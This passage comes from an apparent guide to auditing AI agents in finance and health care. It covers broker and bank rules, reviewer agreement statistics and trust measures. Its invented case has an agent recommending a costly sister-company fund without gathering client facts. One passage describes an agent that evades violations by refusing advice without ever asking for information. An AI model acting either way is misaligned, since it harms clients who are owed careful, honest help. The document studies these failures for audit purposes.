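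| Clinicians can check exempt software | "independently review the basis" | The sources and reasons on the clinician's screen | The clinician sees a bare recommendation |
| Brokers disclose fees and conflicts | "prior to or at the time of the recommendation" | Times of the disclosure and the recommendation | The disclosure is late, missing or incomplete |
| Brokers take care over advice | "reasonable diligence, care, and skill" | Client facts gathered and alternatives compared before the recommendation | The agent recommends without enough facts or without a real comparison |
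| Brokers supervise | "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" | A named supervisor, alerts and the responses to them | Nobody is responsible, or alerts go unanswered |
| Lenders explain refusals | "specific" | The scoring model's output beside the letter | The letter gives a vague reason or the wrong one |

Supervision is the only duty here that a reviewer can't judge from a single trajectory. An agent may behave perfectly in one case even if nobody at the firm is monitoring its work, so the reviewer also needs the firm's written procedures and a series of alerts.

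The reviewer must also know who the customer is, because Regulation Best Interest covers only individuals who invest for themselves or their households. For other customers, such as a company investing spare cash, FINRA instead applies an older rule, *2111. Suitability*, which requires a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer. Both rules list the same basic facts about a customer, such as age, tax status and how soon the customer will need the money, but only Regulation Best Interest expressly forbids brokers to put their own interests first.

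### What brokers' regulators expect of agents

All of these duties still apply when software does the work. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), treats FINRA's rules as technologically neutral, and Rule 3110 leaves final responsibility for supervision with the firm. The chapter warns that agents may act beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that long chains of steps can make a result hard to trace. It suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check the output for errors and bias.

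The model's version number is easy to overlook. If an agent misquoted a fund's fees in March and the firm changed models in April, a compliance officer with no record of the change can't tell whether the March error is a reason to distrust the current agent.

FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). In the report, FINRA suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs, make clear who can shut an agent down, and give agents only narrow access to systems, with no ability to trade, make payments or change accounts.

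That last suggestion conflicts with some of what brokers already do or plan. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post from January 2026, describes agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the transactions, with varying amounts of human oversight. A firm that runs such an agent departs from a suggested practice, which isn't the same as breaking a rule. An audit should report the two separately, because people will soon stop reading reports of violations if a compliance officer also lists departures from suggestions as violations.

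SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 require brokers to make and preserve certain records, including business communications, but how far this duty extends to AI is unsettled. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, find good arguments both for treating a prompt as a software command and for treating it as an internal memo. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) asks whether a prompt is more like an internet search, which has not historically counted as a record, or a message to a colleague, which does. The law firm noted in July 2026 that neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided. Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to consider limiting business use to approved platforms that preserve prompts and outputs, which an auditor would want whatever the regulators decide.

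### Validating models at banks

In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on how banks should validate the models behind decisions such as lending. Validation involves testing whether a model's design is sound and comparing its predictions with what happened. The regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve made the same replacement for the banks it supervises in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

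Even for conventional models, banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the new guidance. The OCC expects it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

Under this exclusion, the guidance covers a conventional scoring model that a lending agent calls, but not the language model that collects the applicant's details, selects what to send to the scoring model and writes the refusal. If the agent enters a monthly figure in the scoring model's annual income field, the bank could validate the scoring model thoroughly and never find the error. A reviewer reading the trajectory would have a good chance of noticing that a nurse's annual income was entered as $5,200.

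In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for the systems that the April guidance leaves out. The OCC (2026) calls them "Super Intelligence", a term it takes from a recent executive order and applies to AI in general, whether or not the systems surpass people. Under the framework, scrutiny depends more on the harm an agent could do than on its sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore deserve more attention than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

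The framework also distinguishes two forms of human control, which leave different evidence. With a human in the loop, someone approves each action before it happens, so a compliance reviewer should find an approval for every action. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the agent and can step in, so the reviewer needs evidence that the monitor was on duty, received the alerts and had a working way to stop the agent. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. It also stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards.

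Examiners are still asking about AI. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, says the OCC and the Federal Reserve raise it in every routine examination, mainly for fact-finding so far. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide. Pape (2026) writes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that it sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A US bank can therefore expect questions about its agent, but there is no official validation standard for the agent to pass. If a vendor claims that an agent "meets model validation requirements", the bank should ask which requirements.

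In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, which explicitly cover AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate each by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and match their controls to the rating.

### An agent recommends a fund to a retiree

Here is an invented case. A 67-year-old man has $120,000 in cash with a broker. He writes to the firm's agent, "I've just retired and the interest on this is terrible. Where should I put it?" The trajectory contains six steps:

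1. The agent opens his profile, which is six years old. It lists him as employed, with a moderate tolerance for risk and no need for the money for at least ten years.
2. It asks whether he is still comfortable with moderate risk. He says yes.
3. It searches the firm's list and picks a bond fund run by a sister company. The fund takes 3% of the money at purchase and 0.8% a year.
4. It compares the fund's share classes, which are versions of the same fund with different fees, and keeps the cheapest one open to him.
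5. It sends him a document that discloses the fees and the link with the sister company, and then recommends the fund.
6. He agrees, and the agent passes the order to an employee, who places it.

A compliance officer can confirm from the log that the disclosure came before the recommendation, that its figures match the fund's current fees, and that the order matches what the man agreed to. The log also shows two problems. His first message contradicts the profile about whether he is retired or employed, and the agent chose a fund first and then compared only versions of that fund.

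The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the duty of care lists retirement among the changes that may mean a firm needs fresh information about a client. It also advises firms to consider alternatives early, starting with other kinds of investment, and the staff probably wouldn't accept a comparison of share classes alone. These are the staff's views, not binding rules, but an officer would need a good reason to depart from them.

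Other items need professional judgement. SEC staff expect brokers always to consider cost, without treating the cheapest option as automatically right. Suppose the firm also offers a similar bond fund with no entry charge and a fee of 0.1% a year, and both funds earn 4% a year before fees. Then:

value = amount invested × (1 + 0.04 − annual fee)^years

| | Invested after entry charge | After one year | After five years |
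|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended fund | $116,400 | $120,125 | $136,255 |
| Cheaper fund | $120,000 | $124,680 | $145,298 |

The recommended fund leaves the investor about $9,000 worse off after five years than the cheaper fund would. After one year he has barely recovered the entry charge. The officer has to decide whether steadier payouts, safer bonds or some other feature of the fund could justify the difference. Two competent officers might disagree, and each should write down a reason. The agent's recommendation would be harder to defend, because the agent never looked at the cheaper fund.

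The remaining items depend on facts the agent never asked for. The log contains nothing about the man's pension, debts, tax position, other savings or plans for the money. The trajectory would be identical whether he needed $80,000 next spring to adapt his house for his wife's wheelchair, or had a generous pension and $400,000 elsewhere and could leave this money alone for 20 years.

The officer can record a failure without knowing which is true. SEC staff believe that firms should generally not make recommendations to a client until they have enough information about that client. They also suggest that a firm document why it considers a fact irrelevant. Asking only about risk tolerance is therefore far from enough. A good audit item requires, for each fact in the profile, either a current value or a written reason for leaving it out.

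Someone has to call the man to find out whether he was harmed. Suppose the officer calls and learns about the wheelchair. The firm cancels the purchase and refunds the entry charge. It then changes the agent so that it must ask when the client will need the money before recommending a fund, and must hand the case to an adviser if the client doesn't know. The officer also searches the logs for other recommendations based on old or missing answers. Software can do that search in minutes once a person has worked out what to search for.

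### Test clients

The officer found the gap in the retiree's case by noticing that a question was missing. Reviewers easily overlook missing questions, especially when the conversation is fluent and the customer is satisfied. Mystery shopping reveals them by using testers who pose as clients and whose facts the evaluator already knows.

A tester playing the retiree would have a sheet listing his pension, his savings and the $80,000 for building work on the house, and would reveal each fact only if the agent asked about it. The evaluator would then compare the sheet with the log and count the important facts the agent failed to discover. A second tester could use the same sheet but mention the building work in the first message. If the agent recommends the fund to the first tester and a savings account to the second, it can use the fact but doesn't ask about it. Real logs rarely allow this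 comparison, because real clients seldom differ in only one respect.

Regulators and economists have used this method on human advisers for years. The UK's Financial Services Authority, in *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013), reported on 231 mystery shops at six firms. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of them. In a further 15%, as in the retiree's case, the adviser hadn't gathered enough information to ensure the advice was suitable.

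Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained testers with different starting portfolios to advisers in the Boston area. Advisers tended to push actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the tester's portfolio was already well diversified and low-cost. Any one of these conversations might have looked reasonable, but the researchers could see the pattern because they had chosen the portfolios and knew that some needed no changes. An AI agent that favours a sister company's funds could be just as hard to catch by reviewing its logs one at a time.

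Testers also see the service as the client does. A log may show that the agent sent a disclosure, but a tester can see that on a phone the document is behind a small link below the "Invest" button. Logs also contain little information about people who gave up. A tester with poor eyesight or hesitant English can report that the agent repeated a question so many times that a real client would have left.

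The method has drawbacks. Testers need accounts that pass identity checks, and the firm has to stop their orders before they reach the market. A tester with no money at stake may also accept advice that would worry a real retiree. Language models could play the clients more cheaply, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found that simulated users tend to volunteer information. This is a serious flaw here, because if a simulated retiree mentions the wheelchair unprompted, the test can't show whether the agent would have asked about it.

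### Finance professionals as graders

There is less public evidence from expert grading in finance than in health. Physicians reviewed the tasks in PhysicianBench and graded other doctors' answers in ClinConsensus, but there seems to be no public study of similar size in which compliance officers graded agents' trajectories against rules such as Regulation Best Interest. The failure rates from Bank-World and CXBench concern financial rules, but they come from benchmark tasks, not from compliance officers' reviews of real clients' cases.

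The nearest thing is probably *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that covers 44 occupations, including financial managers, investment analysts and personal financial advisers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Others from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. That model, Claude Opus 4.1, is now old, and newer ones would presumably do better.

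For an auditor, the limits of the design matter more than the score. The public set has five tasks per occupation, so only about 25 are from finance. Graders chose which finished document they preferred without seeing the steps the model took to produce it. An experienced adviser could well prefer a clear, attractive retirement plan without being able to tell that the model never compared the recommended fund with any alternative.

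Confidentiality probably explains part of the gap. Banks are generally not allowed to publish what examiners tell them, and brokers have little reason to publicise their agents' failures. Client records are also private, but health researchers have dealt with the same problem by using simulated records. Finance researchers could similarly test several firms' agents on invented clients and pay compliance officers to grade the trajectories.

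### Following the rule and serving the client

An agent can follow every rule and still serve a client badly. Suppose the retiree's agent had asked all the right questions, compared ten funds and recommended a reasonable one. An auditor might pass every item even if the man never understood that he would lose $3,600 on the first day. Likewise, the lisinopril renewal could have a doctor's approval, a notice about AI and properly limited use of data, and the patient would still double her dose after reading "as usual".

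An agent can also break a rule while doing little or no harm. If it tells a man with swollen lips to call an ambulance but leaves out the notice that AI wrote the message, it may have broken California's rule while saving his life. The careless recommendation to the retiree may do him little harm beyond the extra fees if he turns out to have a large pension and plenty of other savings, but it was still a breach. Regulation Best Interest applies "at the time the recommendation is made", so whether a recommendation complies doesn't depend on later results, such as a fall in the market.

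Some financial rules require more than disclosure. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-20* repeats the SEC staff's reminder that disclosing a conflict does not alone satisfy the duty to act in an investor's best interest. The UK's Consumer Duty goes further. It requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" and, where appropriate, to test whether customers understand what they read. An auditor can't fully check compliance with a rule like that from the agent's log alone.

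It is therefore safer to record separate verdicts on the rule and the client for each case than to combine them into a compliance score where one can offset the other. If clients often fare badly although the agent passes every item, the rubric is probably missing something. If an agent repeatedly breaks a rule without apparent harm, the firm still has to fix it, since a regulator may act before anyone is harmed. Separate verdicts also expose an agent that avoids violations by withholding help. An agent that tells every retiree "I can't advise you without more information" but never asks for the information would pass every compliance check while leaving the man's $120,000 earning very little interest.

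## Choosing reviewers and measuring how far they agree

Two competent compliance officers could disagree about whether steadier payouts justify the retiree's expensive fund. If only one of them reviews the case, the disagreement goes unnoticed and the verdict depends on which officer it was. An evaluator therefore has to decide who reviews, how many people review each case and how to handle disagreements, and then report how often reviewers disagreed.

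### Matching reviewers to items

The rubric for the lisinopril renewal has questions for several kinds of reviewers. A pharmacist can judge whether the agent handled an interaction properly, and a doctor can judge whether the woman should still take the drug. Neither can say how a patient will read "as usual". In the retiree's case, a compliance officer can check the disclosure, but a working adviser can better judge whether the agent seriously compared funds. It usually makes more sense for reviewers to score only the items they are qualified to judge.

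Seniority matters more for some items than others. A pharmacy student can confirm that the agent retrieved a potassium result, but deciding whether a slightly high result should have stopped the renewal takes experience. In *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, three cardiologists and three medical students rated 300 chatbot answers about heart disease. An evaluator who mixes levels of experience should report each group's ratings separately, or the students' ratings may hide a danger that only the specialists noticed. A panel of only leading specialists may also apply different standards from ordinary practitioners. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) suggests including raters with different amounts of experience for this reason.

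Reviewers should also have no stake in the result. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, the three senior physiotherapists who scored the summaries also co-wrote the paper. They didn't know which summaries came from a model, which reduces the risk of bias, but reviewers from outside the study would have been better.

### What health studies have done

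In August 2026, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged language models' answers. All but one of the studies tested ChatGPT. The reviewers in these studies looked for many different qualities, which Yang and colleagues grouped into six indicators:

| Indicator | What reviewers looked for | Studies, out of 71 |
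|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct, current facts that follow guidelines and have sound sources | 56 |
| Relevance | An answer to the actual question that suits the person and is usable | 38 |
| Completeness | All the essential points, in enough detail | 37 |
| Clarity | Understandable wording in a logical order | 27 |
| Safety | No harmful or confusing advice, and warnings where needed | 18 |
| Consistency | Stable answers without contradictions | 13 |

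Surprisingly, only a quarter of the studies assessed safety. None of the six indicators covers an agent's steps or use of tools, and Yang and colleagues note that agents may need extra indicators, such as planning and recovery from errors.

Panels were small. Forty-seven studies had five reviewers or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. In 51 studies, all the reviewers were clinicians from the same specialty. Most panels used five-point scales or rubrics that the researchers wrote themselves, and few used a validated instrument.

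The limitation that the studies reported most often was the subjectivity of their reviewers. They also reported having too few reviewers or too narrow a mix, no standard measures, rating scales that were hard to apply, and a limited range of questions and settings. Yang and colleagues add that studies used the same word differently. For example, "usefulness" referred to relevance in some studies and to completeness or clarity in others. Some studies also made the mistake of asking clinicians, rather than patients, how well patients would understand an answer.

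*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and proposed a standard framework, QUEST. Its five headings are quality of information, understanding and reasoning, style, potential for harm, and trust. The paper recommends six reviewers for clinical uses and four for education or research. After training, the reviewers score, discuss and score again until they reach an acceptable level of agreement. The recommended numbers come from the upper end of the range used in earlier studies, not from a calculation of how many reviewers a reliable verdict needs.

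Researchers have since adopted QUEST's headings more readily than its procedure. In *Four general‐purpose large language models*, three knee surgeons scored 13 dimensions, and the final score was the average of all 13, so a clear style could offset a harmful answer. The physiotherapists scored only the five headings, and their study used medians. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, five experts scored seven dimensions. In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, four reviewers answered both yes/no and five-point items, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. None of these panels had six members, and QUEST scores from different studies are barely comparable.

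### How many reviewers, and how to train them

Two reviewers can reveal a disagreement, and a third can settle it by majority vote, at least on yes/no items. If each reviewer is right about 80% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But real reviewers' mistakes are related, because people who trained together tend to overlook the same things, so a second pharmacist from the same clinic may add less than one from elsewhere.

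*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to reach statistically significant results. Its data included judgments of toxic text, on which opinions vary widely. Extra reviewers probably add less on questions such as whether the agent ran the interaction check, since the answer is usually in the log.

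Not every reviewer has to see every case. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, two panels of three experts both assessed the same 20 patients and divided the rest between them, so the researchers could test whether the panels applied the same standard. Two pharmacists at a clinic could each review a shared set of prescription renewals and half of the rest.

Reviewers should score some practice cases before the review starts. Tam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that is evaluating summaries of emergency department notes. Four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist receive two hours of training and score the same ten summaries. They discuss where their scores differed, and the hospital revises its guidelines before they score the rest. For an agent, the practice set should include awkward cases, such as one where the agent rightly handed the patient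 to a doctor halfway through. It should also include one or two cases with a planted fault, to check whether reviewers are reading the log.

Reviewers who spend days of training discussing cases until they agree may end up reporting the group's opinion instead of their own. It is safer to measure agreement on new cases that nobody has discussed, and to publish the level of agreement from the first round as well as the last.

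### Hiding who did the work

Reviewers who know that an AI wrote something may judge it more harshly, or forgive mistakes they would not accept from a colleague. Blinding means hiding the source from them. Of the studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 29% reported blinding their reviewers and 14% reported not blinding them. Most of the others gave no information about it.

Removing a model's name is not enough to hide its identity from reviewers, since models have recognisable habits. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* also removed characteristic opening and closing phrases and the lists of references, so its reviewers could no longer judge the references.

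Blinding is harder for agents because a log full of tool calls is obviously not the work of a human pharmacist. Evaluators can first show reviewers only the order and the patient message, mixed with orders and messages from human staff, and collect those scores before opening the log. They can still hide which model or version produced the log, which matters most when a clinic is choosing between two agents. They can also test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the source of each item. If nearly every guess is correct, the blinding failed. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* asked patients to say whether AI had generated each answer.

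Each reviewer should see the cases in a different random order, because people get tired and their standards drift. If a pharmacist reads all of one agent's cases in the morning and all of another's in the afternoon, a change in the pharmacist's standards could look like a difference between the agents.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how closely reviewers' scores match when they score the same cases independently. Suppose two pharmacists each pass or fail the same 100 prescription renewals. They both pass 85 and both fail 5. On the other 10, each pharmacist fails 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90 of the 100 renewals, so their raw agreement is 0.90.

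That figure flatters them. Each pharmacist passes 90% of the renewals, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Both would pass a case with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a chance agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

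κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Labels for values between 0 and 1 are not standard. A kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" on the scale in *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines* but weak on the one in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*.

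Kappa also depends heavily on how common failures are. If the pharmacists had both passed 45 renewals, both failed 45 and split on 10, their raw agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0.80. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether comments in human reviews of research papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the comments, yet kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the same data. For the pharmacists' original 100 renewals, AC1 would be about 0.88.

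Tam and colleagues suggest repeating the rounds of review until kappa is at least 0.7, but any fixed kappa target requires reviewers to agree more often when the agent is good and rarely fails. If two pharmacists each pass half the cases, they need to agree on 85 out of 100 to reach 0.7. If they each pass 90%, they need to agree on about 95.

The clinic probably most wants to know whether the pharmacists recognise the same failures, which neither kappa nor AC1 measures. Of the 15 renewals that at least one pharmacist failed, both failed only five. Publishing the four counts behind any kappa is worthwhile because it lets readers work this out.

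Cohen's kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, between two reviewers who sort cases into categories. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of reviewers, any type of scale and missing scores, so it suits a rota in which each pharmacist sees only some of the cases. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between cases. It suits numerical ratings such as compliance scores, preferably with at least three reviewers and 30 varied cases.

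The ICC has several versions that can give different results, and Geijer and colleagues stress that researchers must say which one they used. If one reviewer always scores exactly ten points below another, the gap lowers an ICC that measures absolute agreement but not one that measures consistency. With a pass mark of 80%, those ten points could decide whether the agent passes, so absolute agreement is the right choice.

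Disagreement between raters matters less when a study compares scores than when it relies on their absolute values. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between individual raters, but all four gave the AI higher average scores than the human audiologists. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs. The raters could disagree about what deserves a score of 4 and still agree about which consultation was better. Agreement on which was better wouldn't be enough to show that the AI is safe to use, because safety depends on what a 4 means.

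### What a disagreement means

The simplest explanation for a disagreement between reviewers is that one of them made a mistake. A pharmacist may have missed a tool call in the log, for example, and pointing it out resolves the disagreement. Reviewers can also be inconsistent with themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice. On cases of atypia, a borderline finding, they matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Including a few unannounced repeat cases in the queue shows how consistent each reviewer is.

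Other splits come from vague items or missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the verdicts of 186 physicians on HealthBench, who split on 22.5% of the items they graded. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians split 28% of the time when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13% when nothing was uncertain and 13% when the medicine itself was uncertain. Doctors can apparently agree that an answer handles an open question well, as long as they know enough about the patient. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so better case descriptions would not remove every disagreement, but they are an easy improvement. For an agent, that means giving every reviewer the same patient record and complete log.

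Disagreements are hardest to resolve when professionals have read the responses carefully but want different things from them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute practice session, and didn't know which model had written each response. Agreement was still poor on all eight scales, with a single-reviewer intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 threshold for poor agreement. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

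Reviewers agreed least on the scale for boundaries and disclaimers. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the AI to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2, and the average of 3 matched neither opinion.

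Adding reviewers would make the statistics look better without settling anything. If a single reviewer's ICC is r, the ICC for the average of k reviewers is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Across all the scales, r was 0.27, which gives a reliability of about 0.53 for the average of three psychiatrists' ratings. Averaging nine would raise it to 0.77, which counts as excellent. But the nine would still disagree about whether an AI has to identify itself as an AI, and a score that depends on how many of them hold each view only measures the panel's opinions.

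The ICC of 0.09 comes from three psychiatrists rating one set of responses, so it warrants some caution. The ICC also falls when the cases are all of similar quality, a weakness similar to kappa's. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their average by about half a point on a five-point scale, which is less disagreement than the ICC might suggest.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping their scores separate. That seems right for the underlying dispute, but a better rubric could still isolate it by asking questions that all three psychiatrists could answer in the same way, such as "Did the response say that it came from an AI?" and "Did it suggest professional help?" Whether a service requires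 both is a policy decision, and the people responsible for the service should make it openly instead of averaging the experts' scores.

Written reasons help distinguish the three kinds of disagreement. If two pharmacists describe different events, one has misread the log. If they describe the same events but understand the item differently, the evaluator should rewrite the item. If they agree on the events and the item's meaning but still reach different verdicts, the report should include both opinions.

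### Settling a split verdict

Sometimes an evaluator needs a single verdict from reviewers who disagree, for example to calculate a failure rate. The usual method is discussion, which is very effective at producing agreement. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected brain disease. Average consensus rose from 52% before they met to 94% afterwards, but their confidence in the diagnoses, which had averaged 85%, didn't rise. Some may have given way without changing their minds. A senior doctor or a forceful speaker can easily dominate such a meeting, so the study had a facilitator make sure everyone was heard.

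Reviewers should record their own scores before any discussion. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians discussed each of 110 images until they were unanimous, and nobody kept their individual ratings. Readers therefore can't calculate how far the clinicians agreed at first, or tell which cases were obvious and which took long discussion.

A third reviewer can break ties, but the measured accuracy can depend on which cases that reviewer sees. A study of software that spots problems with dental braces, *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence in detecting common orthodontic braces*, used an outside expert only when the software and a panel of three disagreed. The expert saw both answers before deciding. Suppose the software and the panel differ on 20 of 200 cases and the expert sides with the software on eight of them. The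 software's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. This procedure can never lower the software's score, because nobody rechecks the 180 cases where it agreed with the panel, and both may have been wrong about some of those.

*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* has a better design. Five emergency physicians read the ECGs without seeing the AI's output, and their majority vote decided each reading. A cardiologist decided the ECGs that had no majority and reviewed a random sample of those the majority had called negative.

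Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers can make their judgments less accurate if the answer contains useful information. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the plan for a trial of two bowel scans, describes the dilemma. A panel that sees the result under test may rely on it too much, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Without the result, the panel may get the diagnosis wrong. Some panels give an opinion first, then see the result and decide again. The trial's planners considered this too slow for a large study, but it could work for a few disputed prescription renewals. The pharmacist would write down what should happen to the prescription, then look at what the agent did.

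The last option is to drop the disputed cases, which is quick but usually a bad idea. If the clinic drops the ten renewals its pharmacists disagreed on, it is left with 5 failures in 90, or 5.6%. The failure rate for all 100 could be from 5% to 15%, depending on who was right, and reporting that range is more honest. Disputed cases are also likely to be the difficult ones, so dropping them makes the agent look better and hides the reviewers' disagreement.

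### What happened on one development team

Few teams follow all of this advice. The university team that Szymanski and colleagues observed started well. It wanted teaching experts to judge its chatbot, and had drafted criteria from online guides. The developers realised these were too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, to improve them.

The experts found the work confusing. They had to assess the criteria an LLM judge was meant to apply, not the chatbot itself, and several kept losing track of which they were assessing. One wanted to see the criteria in advance. Another wanted to change the wording and immediately see how the judge's scores changed, but the team had no tool for that. Most of the edits were minor.

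The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations, which meant reading each one in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a score and a reason. This was so tedious that the developers took over, believing the workshops had taught them how the experts would score. The developers also used the LLM judge, adjusting its instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. Its scores could still change when someone added to the prompt.

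This was one team working in education, so its experience can't show how common the pattern is in hospitals or banks. Each step was reasonable given the time available, but together they moved the scoring from experts to developers and software. A team in the same position could ask experts and developers to score the same 20 conversations independently, then calculate kappa before making the switch. It should also test the LLM judge on cases that nobody used to adjust its instructions. Otherwise, the judge will appear to match human scores more closely than it does.

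The developers also began to discount criteria on which most scores were perfect, because these didn't help them distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model. That makes sense for comparing two chatbots, but an audit of a renewal agent must keep an item such as confirming the patient's identity even if every agent passes it for months, because a single failure could send one patient's drugs to another.

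## Designing a study of trust, satisfaction and clarity

Researchers need a user study to find out how many tablets a patient will take tomorrow, even if two pharmacists agree that the renewal agent confirmed her identity. Such a study can measure trust, satisfaction and clarity by asking people about them or by watching what people do, and the two methods often give different results.

| | Asking | Observing |
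|---|---|---|
| Trust | A trust questionnaire | Whether users follow good advice and reject bad advice |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the service, or willingness to recommend it | Whether users return, give up or ask for a human |
| Clarity | A rating of how easy the message was | Whether users can explain the message and act on it correctly |

### Trust as an attitude and as behaviour

Researchers usually treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, as *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) does in its study of people looking for health information. A patient may distrust an agent but use it because the clinic has closed its phone line, or trust it and still call the pharmacist.

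The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". The evaluator reverses the unfavourable ratings by subtracting each from 8, then averages all 12. A patient who gives every favourable statement a 5 and every unfavourable one a 2 scores (7 × 5 + 5 × 6) / 12, or about 5.4. An evaluator who forgets to reverse the ratings would get 3.75 and understate the patient's trust.

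McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale on people who read short stories about AI systems. A medical diagnosis app averaged 4.66 when it performed well in the story and 2.66 when it performed badly. They also made a shorter version that is easier to repeat during a long study, with three items on how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it.

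None of the three items mentions honesty, which matters if an agent recommends a sister company's fund. Even so, readers using the short version rated a shopping assistant that had hidden its sponsored results lower than an honest one, with averages of 2.92 and 5.30. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a longer alternative with 19 items and a separate subscale for the developers' intentions.

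McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores strongly predicted whether people said they would follow a system's recommendation, but they didn't test whether anyone did. The link between trust and behaviour can be much weaker. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, trust ratings explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Among people who saw the same kind of explanation, those with higher trust tended to follow the AI less, so the direction of the link depended on how the researchers grouped the data.

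Asking users whether they intend to rely on an agent provides some information but doesn't measure reliance itself. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), people who knew a financial situation well intended to rely more on AI advice about it, while their trust rose less. To measure reliance, researchers have to record decisions. They note whether users follow an agent's advice or, if the agent acts by itself, whether users open the details before approving an action, correct it or call a human. Chat logs record what users type next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, leave most later decisions unobserved.

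### An agent that is right 80 times out of 100

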